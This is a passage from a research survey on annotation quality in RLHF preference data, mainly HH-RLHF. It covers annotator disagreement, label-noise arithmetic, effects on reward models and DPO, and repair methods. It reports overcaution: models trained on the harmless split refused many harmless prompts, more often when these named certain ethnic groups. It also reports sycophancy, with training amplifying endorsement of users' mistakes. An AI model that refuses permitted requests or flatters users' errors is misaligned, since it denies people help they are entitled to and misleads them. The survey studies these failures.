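A proper test for position bias would show the same pair to different people in opposite orders. A simpler precaution is to shuffle the order for every comparison. Annotators may still favour one side, but the resulting errors will be unrelated to what the replies contain. They act like random flips, because a reward model isn't given the replies' positions on the screen and so can't learn to prefer one side. It can learn to favour length, confidence and agreement, because those are in the text.

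## Do labels depend on who annotates, and is disagreement an error?

HH-RLHF's files do not identify its workers, so evidence about how annotators' backgrounds affect labels has to come from other datasets. On average, background explains little of the variation in people's ratings, but on some topics it can determine the majority label.

### Background and culture

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. They then removed 19 people for poor work, leaving 104.

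In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings together with a larger set from India and the United States. In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. At these rates, a majority in a pool of only White and Black raters would call the conversation unsafe only if less than 59% of the pool were White. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual, and the groups are small.

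*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the average effect. In the study, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation is between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain.

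Broad categories also miss much of what makes annotators differ. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that people's earlier labels predict their judgements better than their demographics do. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed two halves of the annotators in the cross-cultural dataset D3CODE. The only trait that had an effect by itself in both halves was how much a person cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm.

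These are mostly judgements of safety or harm. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied preferences between replies in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to chat with 21 language models and score up to four replies side by side. When they ranked the models separately for each region, one model fell seven places in Asia and another rose seven in Africa. Some of this is noise, since random samples of 100 participants could barely separate the top ten models. Participants from different backgrounds also asked about different things, but people who asked nearly the same question still had different preferences.

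Nationality is a poor predictor of which replies a person will prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for the Community Alignment project, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Participants chose between replies written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country.

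Annotators can only express such differences in values if the replies differ in the same way. When the team sampled four ordinary replies from a language model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. HH-RLHF's paired replies came from similar models, so workers with very different values may have given the same labels because the replies didn't differ on those values.

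### Experts and crowdworkers

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts with crowdworkers in MultiPref, where two people from each group judged every pair. The two experts agreed with each other, and so did the two crowdworkers, on 2,885 pairs. The groups preferred opposite replies on 9.2% of these. Jha considers this a minimum, because pairs where members of the same group agree tend to be easier.

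The figure doesn't show that expertise caused the reversals. Suppose experts and crowdworkers are equally good, and each person independently picks the better reply 80% of the time. Two people from the same group are then both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. When each group agrees internally, the groups will pick opposite replies in

2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%

of cases. Chance alone could therefore produce a figure like Jha's. A fair baseline would compare two pairs of experts with each other, but MultiPref has only two experts per pair, and those two gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

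Experts and crowdworkers also ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Switching from one group's labels to the other's typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points. This systematic difference is small, but Jha calculates that it would probably reorder a ranking of ten or more models. Neither result shows how much experts would help with questions in their own field, where they have the clearest advantage.

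### What a workforce of twenty implies

About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of HH-RLHF, an average of 4% each. If one of them always chose the reply with a bulleted list, and everyone else chose it half the time, lists would win 52% of comparisons instead of 50%, a small bias across the whole dataset.

One worker's preference can have a much larger effect within a topic than across the whole dataset, because the workers wrote their own prompts. If the worker who likes lists also wrote half the conversations about gardening, lists would win 75% of the gardening comparisons. A reward model trained on them could learn that people want lists when they ask about gardening, although the pattern comes from one person.

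A small workforce can also be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose half the public firmly prefers short replies and the other half firmly prefers detailed ones. In a random sample of 20 people, at least 12 will share the same preference about half the time. When that happens, and all 20 people contribute the same number of labels, at least 60% of the labels will favour one style even though the public is evenly split. Collecting more labels from the same 20 people does not correct this.

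Kirk and colleagues showed a similar effect with PRISM. They let random groups of 10 to 100 participants choose their favourite model, then checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated lower. Groups of 100 White Americans chose well for the US population as a whole but worse for people who were not White.

The full size of HH-RLHF's workforce is unclear. Zhang and colleagues list 115 annotators, but that is also the number of general workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, so it probably doesn't cover the whole workforce.

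### Working conditions

Researchers have measured very little about how working conditions affect preference labels. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend short tasks because long or complex ones tire annotators and lead to mistakes, but they did not measure this. Anthropic remarked that paying per task encouraged quicker conversations, but this concerns speed, not label accuracy.

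The evidence of careless work is somewhat better. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people, 15% of their raters, for reasons that included finishing suspiciously quickly and giving every conversation the same label. They did not test whether pay or tiredness was responsible.

The effect of distress on labels is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain may change what annotators reward. For example, an annotator who has spent weeks reading violent threats might start to favour replies that offer immediate, intense emotional reassurance. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, a reply's score depends partly on the annotator's state, and the reward model learns from an average over the states in the data.

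Suppose rested annotators choose the more reassuring reply 50% of the time and strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If strained annotators supply 30% of the labels, the reassuring reply wins

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%

of comparisons. More labels collected under the same conditions will still give 56%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions, an audit procedure for public models and a plan for a pilot study, but no evidence that the effect exists. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. Preference annotators might experience strain if they also do that other work, or if the preference task itself contains harmful material. HH-RLHF's red-teaming workers saw such material, but without worker IDs or timestamps, researchers cannot compare a person's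 labels before and after exposure.

An audit of finished models would be weaker evidence than such a comparison, because a developer may have deliberately made a model unusually reassuring.

Annotators may also use a chatbot to do their work. This is very unlikely to have affected HH-RLHF's original labels, because Bai and colleagues published their paper in April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The risk is greater for labels collected now. In an experiment reported in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers hired 165 crowdworkers to label texts, blocked copying and pasting, and used bot detection. The crowdworkers still agreed with other human annotators less often than language models did. The experiment doesn't show how many would have used AI without these precautions.

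AI help can influence labels even when researchers provide it openly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators on subjective tasks tended to move towards an AI model's suggestions.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that people often answer without a settled opinion. To test this, they looked for people in PRISM and PluriHarms who had rated two similar prompts, or replies to two similar prompts. They used software to score how similar the prompts were, with 1 as a perfect match. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings.

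| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Quality of replies | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rate per annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures do not measure inconsistency well, because only 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had identical replies. In the other 71, the different ratings may correctly reflect differences in quality.

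The median rate of 56.4% has a similar problem. One of the paper's robustness checks lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same threshold, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four replies each, so pairing the replies that participants scored side by side would give up to 48,066 pairs. The count of 43,933, and probably the 56.4% rate as well, therefore seems to come mostly from people giving different scores to different replies, as the task required.

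More convincing examples come from 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person rated the same friendly response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference to report. Carelessness could explain some of them. Several published examples include a score of exactly 50, which may mean the person never moved the slider. The team selected only inconsistent cases, so these examples do not show how often people contradict themselves.

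The PluriHarms test used only seven pairs of prompts, and similar prompts can deserve different ratings. In four of the pairs, the team considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, they considered a prompt asking how to win the trust of children under 12 online more harmful than one asking the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16.

The team judged the other three pairs equivalent. On those, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. The largest gap was between two prompts about manipulating the boron in a nuclear reactor while disabling or ignoring its safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0. That gap is hard to defend, but the average ratings also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, so people may have read one prompt as sabotage and the other as reckless engineering.

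Neither dataset directly tests how often people reverse a choice between two replies. Someone who rates a reply 87 one day and 54 the next may still prefer it to the alternative both times.

### The 18.6% of harm labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. This result uses another measure of inconsistency, which they calculated for each person within each theme, such as privacy or child harm:

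inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

They repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

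Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The published 18.6% appears to be the two groups combined, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing inconsistent annotators affected about one prompt in nine rather than one in five.

A high ratio can also reflect careful judgement. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who rates a harmless privacy question 5 and a request for help with stalking 95 will have a higher ratio than someone who rates every privacy prompt 80 and every money prompt 20. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points higher on average, so filtering makes the labels stricter, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes them more accurate.

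### Should a minority label count as an error?

The best argument for averaging is that a developer usually has to train one model for everyone, and much of what people want from it is the same. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *PRISM-X*, which brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences to one without that training. Adapting the model to each person's own earlier ratings helped only marginally more. However, PRISM had asked each person for just six conversations, which may be too few to learn an individual's taste.

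Averaging ratings is harder to defend when the same people are repeatedly outvoted. In the lynching example, a mostly White crowd would outvote most of the Black raters, and adding more raters in the same proportions would only make that result look more certain. Aroyo and colleagues therefore call differences between raters "diversity" rather than bias. In PRISM, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time.

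Researchers who value disagreement still have to decide which disagreements to keep. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with everyone else as one sign that a rater might be unreliable. They checked those raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone, but a rule like this can remove the very perspectives that a diverse dataset is supposed to preserve.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when people have no preference, averaging their answers does not reveal a shared view, and preserving those answers as minority opinions invents a disagreement. The ratings of "Hello" show that people can give answers without having a preference, but the evidence does not establish how common this is.

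Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If annotators are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has miscounted. If they are deciding whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience, and there may be no single correct label. Strict instructions can make annotators agree on such questions but produce less sensible answers. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose detailed rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

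Most preference pairs contain some of each. Two replies about a medicine may differ in accuracy, length and warmth, and the annotator has to weigh all three in a single choice. Averaging annotators' labels seems reasonable for disagreements over things like length, which *Diverging Preferences* found to be common, because a slightly long reply does little harm to someone who wanted a short one. It is much less reasonable for judgements about abuse aimed at a particular group, because a wrong answer mostly harms members of that group.

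### A test for telling them apart

Asking the same people twice separates firm disagreement from wavering, and the results also show how much there is of each. Suppose each annotator has some fixed probability p of choosing reply A, and makes each choice independently. An annotator contradicts their own earlier answer with probability 2p(1 − p). Two different annotators also disagree through wavering, but any difference between their values of p adds to it. Across many annotators,

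disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × variance of p

If two annotators disagree on 30% of pairs, and annotators contradict their own earlier labels on 18%, then lasting differences between annotators account for the remaining 12 percentage points, or 40% of the disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a separate session so that people don't answer from memory. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to measure an individual's consistency precisely. With 20 repeats, an estimated self-contradiction rate of 20% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

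Asking annotators the same question again doesn't show whether a consistent answer reflects their values or a mistaken belief. Someone who believes the Titanic sank in 1913 will probably choose the wrong reply both times. For factual pairs, researchers could give annotators the checked facts and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, an error probably caused it. If two people still disagree about which comments on a poem are more helpful, there may be no error to correct.

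## What do bad labels do to the trained model?

Randomly flipped labels make a reward model's predictions less confident, but they usually don't change its rankings as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Biases that annotators share are more damaging because later training can exaggerate them.

### How random flips weaken the signal

Suppose that, without labelling errors, annotators would prefer reply A to reply B a share p of the time, and that a random share ε of the labels then flips. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped:

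observed preference for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p at 90% and ε at 25%, the observed preference rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25, or 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reply A's lead in score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that the best-fitting reward model reproduces the observed rate, not the true one, and that DPO does too.

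| Noise rate | A true 90% preference looks like | Score gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 4 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |

The last column, 1 / (1 − 2ε)², is roughly how many times as many labels it takes to detect a slight preference with the same confidence. The multiple is higher for one-sided preferences. More data can therefore make up for random flips, but the number of labels needed rises steeply when more than 30% are flipped, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

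Flipped labels also shrink large score gaps more than small ones. A noise rate of 25% shrinks the gap for a true 60% preference by about half, and the gap for a true 99% preference by more than three quarters, from 4.60 to 1.07. A reply recommending a dangerous dose of medicine, which almost everyone would reject, then scores only slightly lower than one that nine in ten people would reject.

The size of the gap matters because it determines how far the language model changes. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of each reply by an exponential of its score. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and the penalty for drifting from that model is set so that one point of score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The trained model then writes the worse reply 10% of the time if the labels were clean and 30% of the time if 25% of them were flipped, even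 though the reward model ranks the replies correctly in both cases. A developer could weaken the penalty to compensate, but this would also increase the effect of every other error in the scores.

### Errors that depend on the replies

The calculation assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that this is unrealistic, since annotators make more mistakes on some content than on others. They keep the same formula but give each pair its own ε, which they estimate from features such as reply length and how predictable the text is to a language model.

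The difference can be large. Suppose ε is 10% on 70% of pairs and 60% on the other 30%, where the worse reply is more polished. The average noise rate is still 25%, but a true 90% preference appears as 82% in the first group and 42% in the second. The reward model therefore learns the wrong order for 30% of the pairs, and more labels from the same annotators would only reinforce this error.

The noise rate alone therefore can't predict how much harm labelling errors will do. A larger dataset can overcome random flips in 25% of the labels, but a smaller share of errors that all favour confident falsehoods could teach a model to write them.

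### Flipping labels on purpose

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tests the effect of randomly flipped labels. The researchers trained reward models from four language models on HH-RLHF and three other preference datasets, after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of pairs. The table gives each reward model's accuracy with 30% of pairs flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

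| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The paper concludes that flipping labels does not affect performance until 30% to 40% of them are flipped. This understates the harm for HH-RLHF, because the paper reports accuracy as a percentage of peak accuracy, and guessing is already right 50% of the time. If a reward model's peak accuracy on HH-RLHF is 70%, about what Anthropic's own model achieved, guessing would score 71% of the peak. On that assumption, the 78.9% for Llama 2 means an accuracy of 55%, so the model has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The other three would have accuracies between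 62% and 65%, a more modest loss.

There is no clear trend with model size. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost the most on HH-RLHF. The chat version lost the least, possibly because Meta had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

The researchers also looked at how confident the 7-billion-parameter reward models were on RewardBench. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, and this happened at lower flip rates for models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. The flip formula supports this, because each round of flips multiplies the remaining signal by (1 − 2ε). If HH-RLHF starts with 20% noise, flipping 30% of its labels leaves 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of the signal, while a dataset that starts with 5% noise keeps 36%.

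But noise may not be the whole explanation, because the paper also found that the two replies in an HH-RLHF pair are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, so even perfect labels might produce small score gaps. Confidence also fell quickly for LMSYS, yet accuracy stayed above 92% of its peak with every starting model, so confidence can fall without a large loss of accuracy.

Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels reduced the average difference between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was overconfident, and the flips pulled its predictions towards 50%. A smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean a better reward model, because one that predicted 50% for every comparison would score even better on this measure but be useless for training.

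The experiments did not include SHP, because Reddit had restricted the use of its data.

### Larger harm to the final model

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the final language model instead of the reward model. They found that increasing noise by ten percentage points can cut the model's win rate by 30 points.

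The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, then wrote pairs of replies. The large model's scores supplied the labels, and the researchers added a chosen amount of noise before training the small model with DPO. Finally, the large model judged how often the trained model's replies beat those of the version before DPO. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for HH-RLHF. (They call the second dataset "Anthropic-Helpful", but its 161,000 training pairs match the helpful and harmless splits combined.)

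The harm was far from even:

- Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise cost less than ten points of win rate.
- Above 40%, ten more points cost 20 to 30.
- At 45%, the trained model still beat its starting version more than half the time.
- At 50%, where the labels were pure chance, training made the model worse.

The 30-point figure therefore applies only to very noisy data. Xu and colleagues quote it without that condition, which makes preference training sound more sensitive to bad labels than it is.

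With the condition restored, the two papers largely agree. Both found limited damage at moderate noise rates and much more at high ones, as the formula predicts. Going from 10% to 20% noise leaves three quarters of the remaining signal, but going from 40% to 45% leaves only half. The papers differ in what they measured. Accuracy counts a pair as correct whenever the better reply scores higher, by any margin. The final model also depends on the margin, so it can get worse while the reward model's accuracy barely changes.

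The noise rates also aren't directly comparable. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the large model's scores defined the correct labels, so 30% noise meant that 30% of the labels were wrong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped labels in data that already contained errors. If HH-RLHF had 20% noise at the start, flipping 30% of the labels brought the total to 38%, close to where Gao and colleagues saw the harm accelerate.

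A careful second judge would reverse an estimated 20% to 37% of HH-RLHF labels, as described in an earlier section. If those reversals acted like random flips, the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that reducing noise from 30% to 20% would improve the win rate by less than ten points, a useful but modest gain.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips that were more common on close calls, and random errors in the scores. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm, and they concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three favoured a particular kind of reply. This is a serious gap, because labels that consistently rewarded longer or more agreeable replies could have given a very different result, particularly with a judge that didn't share the bias.

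### Newer experiments

Recent work has mostly tested training methods that allow for flipped labels, which the next section covers. Random flips in 10% to 30% of labels need not ruin a model trained with such a method. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), models trained this way on UltraFeedback with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped beat a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the time, respectively.

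Oddly, the win rate rose as the labels got worse. The method also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped no labels (52.8%), so some of its advantage probably has little to do with the added flips. Its accuracy at predicting clean preferences fell slightly even as its replies won more often, another sign that accuracy is an imperfect guide to the final model's quality.

These experiments add artificial errors, whereas *RLTHF* (2025) tried to correct real ones. It flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that differed from a model's, then used DPO to train one model on the original labels and another on the altered ones. Both beat the starting model, but the one trained on the altered labels improved more. HH-RLHF's existing errors therefore seem to do measurable harm, though a mismatch with a model's label is weak evidence that the original label is wrong.

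### How training amplifies a bias towards agreement

Biases that annotators share affect the trained model differently. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when biased labels make a model more likely to endorse a user's mistake. As an earlier section described, HH-RLHF's labels favour responses that agree with the user, although much of that agreement was deserved.

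Their bias statistic applies to prompts in which the user is wrong. It covers every possible pair of replies in which one endorses the mistake and the other corrects it. Each pair's value is the share of annotators who would prefer the endorsement, converted to the logarithm of the odds, as in the score gap above. The statistic is the average of these values, weighted by how often the starting model writes each reply. A positive average means that the labels favour agreement.

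The researchers prove that if people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model gives endorsements of mistakes a higher average score exactly when this statistic is positive. In that case, a small amount of training against the reward model makes the language model endorse mistakes more often.

The effect can grow when the developer weakens the penalty. In an invented example, a model endorses a certain mistake 20% of the time before training, and annotators prefer the endorsement to the correction in 70% of comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.85. With the same penalty as in the earlier example, training raises the share of endorsements to 37%. The share rises to 76% if the penalty is three times weaker, and to about 95% if it is five times weaker, even though annotators preferred the endorsement in only 70% of comparisons.

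The shift also depends on the starting model. If that model always corrects the mistake, training has no endorsements of the mistake to reinforce, and if it endorses the mistake very rarely, the shift is small. A model that already gives accurate answers consistently is therefore partly protected from biased labels.

The average log-odds can favour the type of reply that loses most pairings. Suppose annotators prefer the endorsement to the correction 60% of the time in nine pairings, but only 1% of the time in a tenth because that endorsement is outrageous. The first nine pairings contribute log-odds of 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model favours corrections overall.

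If 25% of labels are flipped at random, the nine wins shrink to 0.20 each, but the loss shrinks much more, to −1.07, so the average becomes positive. Flips that favour neither side can therefore turn a slight bias against agreement into a slight bias towards it, because they weaken the strongest objections most. The example is invented, and flipped preferences no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the reward model's scores might not follow this arithmetic precisely.

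The proofs make the strong assumptions that comparisons are unlimited, the reward model is flexible enough to fit them, and training reaches the ideal solution. Because the bias persists even with unlimited comparisons, collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove it. The other assumptions matter more. When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the statistic can be slightly positive even when the reward model favours corrections. Under strong training, a few replies with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

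Shapira and colleagues also tested part of the theory on three public reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they instructed a language model to write 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that were accurate. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts and the accurate replies on the rest, so these reward models did not generally score agreement above correction.

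The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the winner more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence that bias in the scores carries over into behaviour. It doesn't establish that human labels caused the bias, because the researchers did not measure the bias statistic on any annotators. They also did not control for length or sentiment, and the supportive replies may have been warmer or less hedged. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, contained no mistake.

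Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies. A worker who believes that muscle turns into fat may ask about it and will then prefer the reply that confirms the belief, while a different annotator might not share the mistake. HH-RLHF had workers label replies to their own prompts, but most of the voters in SHP had not asked the question.

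Nobody appears to have tested whether people favour agreement more when they judge replies to their own prompts. The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer only mixed support. People judge replies to their own prompts in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the lean towards agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships was much weaker in HH-RLHF. A direct test would give the same pairs to the person who wrote the prompt and to a stranger, then compare their choices.

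### What models learned from HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues audited HH-RLHF's content and also trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of it: the helpful split alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without pairs whose prompts contained any of the audit's 50 words for groups of people. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen replies, then trained it with DPO.

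The auditors tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts designed to catch excessive caution and 200 harmful ones.

| Model | Training data | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
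| | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmless split made the models safer. GPT-2 refused more harmful requests and wrote less toxic text. When it was given a toxic opening, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 16%. But the models also refused between a sixth and a third of harmless prompts.

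Many of these "refusals" were really replies saying that the model didn't understand. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can appear in both kinds of reply. When they asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset produced an apology and a request to rephrase the question, while the version trained only on the helpful split attempted an answer. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% for the helpful-only version.

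The likely cause is that nearly half of the chosen replies in the auditors' sample of the harmless split were unhelpful. Correcting flipped labels would not fix this, because many of those labels may already be correct. The published results don't separate the effects of the imitation step and DPO, so it is unclear which contributed more to the behaviour.

Refusals also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The auditors took 25 harmless XSTest prompts about demographic groups and put each of the 50 words into every prompt. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The last two words are more common in the helpful split, so the model had seen them in ordinary conversations.

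Filtering the data partly tests that explanation. It removed only about 4% of training pairs, yet the models then refused fewer harmless prompts for almost every group. On XSTest as a whole, however, Pythia refused slightly more harmless prompts after filtering, and all three models refused fewer harmful ones. The imbalance in group names seems to explain some of the excessive caution, but probably not most of it.

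### Old models and current ones

The auditors chose old models because newer ones have usually had safety training, which makes it hard to tell whether a refusal comes from HH-RLHF or from that earlier training. GPT-2, Pythia and OPT had little or no safety training, and their near-zero refusal rates after helpful-only training confirm that the harmless split taught them to refuse.

The same choice makes the percentages a poor predictor of how current systems behave. A model that can barely follow a question can do little with a vague safety signal except learn a stock phrase. A stronger model might learn from the same pairs to distinguish a question about a group from an insult to it. Developers also now train on several kinds of data, so any one dataset has less influence than it had in these experiments.

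The flip formula and the argument that shared biases persist with more data apply to models of any size. The amount of harm varies by model, though, and most of the experiments here used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the larger reward models favoured agreement about as often as the smallest, so scale alone did not remove that bias within the range tested. None of these studies repeated the audit's test of refusals by group on a recent model, so they don't show whether that disparity was a weakness of GPT-2 or still results from training on HH-RLHF.

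## Can bad labels be found and repaired afterwards?

Software can find many of the obvious errors in HH-RLHF, and models trained on the repaired data usually do better in tests. But nobody seems to have measured how many correct labels these repairs overwrite. Some methods change the data by flipping, softening or deleting suspect labels. Others leave the data alone and change the loss so that a wrong label does less harm.

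### Scoring each pair with ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, giving each one the same pairs in a different order. For each pair they then calculated

preference strength = average over the ten models of (r_chosen − r_rejected)

A negative result means that the models, on average, score the rejected reply higher. This happened for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. A reward model has to fit many similar pairs at once, so it can contradict a label that goes against the general pattern.

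In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen reply is apparently just "That's a tough one", while the rejected one gives advice, and the strength is −5.86. In another, both replies ask the user what kind of running programme they want, and the strength is almost exactly zero. In a third, the chosen reply refuses to give out a singer's home address, the rejected one provides it, and the strength is 9.16.

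To test the measure, the team sorted held-out pairs by strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the workers on 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of the pairs near zero and 16.4% of the weakest group. The team also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time.

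Wang and colleagues tried three repairs. The simplest was to flip the labels in the weakest fifth of the data, which made those pairs useful for training. The second was to use soft labels, which replace the usual loss with

loss = −(1 − α) log P − α log(1 − P)

where P is the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen reply. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With α at 0.1, it is lowest when P is 90%, a score gap of 2.20, and any wider gap increases it. A wrong label can therefore only do limited damage.

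The third repair adds a margin, m, equal to the preference strength:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))

For the home-address pair, a score gap of 3 would normally give a loss of 0.05. With the margin it gives a loss of about 6.2, so training keeps widening the gap. (The published formula puts m outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint.)

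Whether these repairs improved the reward models depends on which labels are treated as correct. The unrepaired model and the one with only a margin were the most accurate on the workers' original labels. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where those labels matched the workers', the accuracy of these two models fluctuated, while the models trained on flipped or softened labels were steadier and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the unrepaired model had overfitted to noise, which is plausible, but a repair that removed a preference the workers consistently held would produce the same result. The pairs with matching labels are the fairest test, although they leave out the disputed labels that a repair is meant to fix.

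The team also used the reward models to train language models. In GPT-4 Turbo's ratings, the repairs clearly improved replies to harmful prompts but improved replies to helpful prompts less.

### HH-Clean

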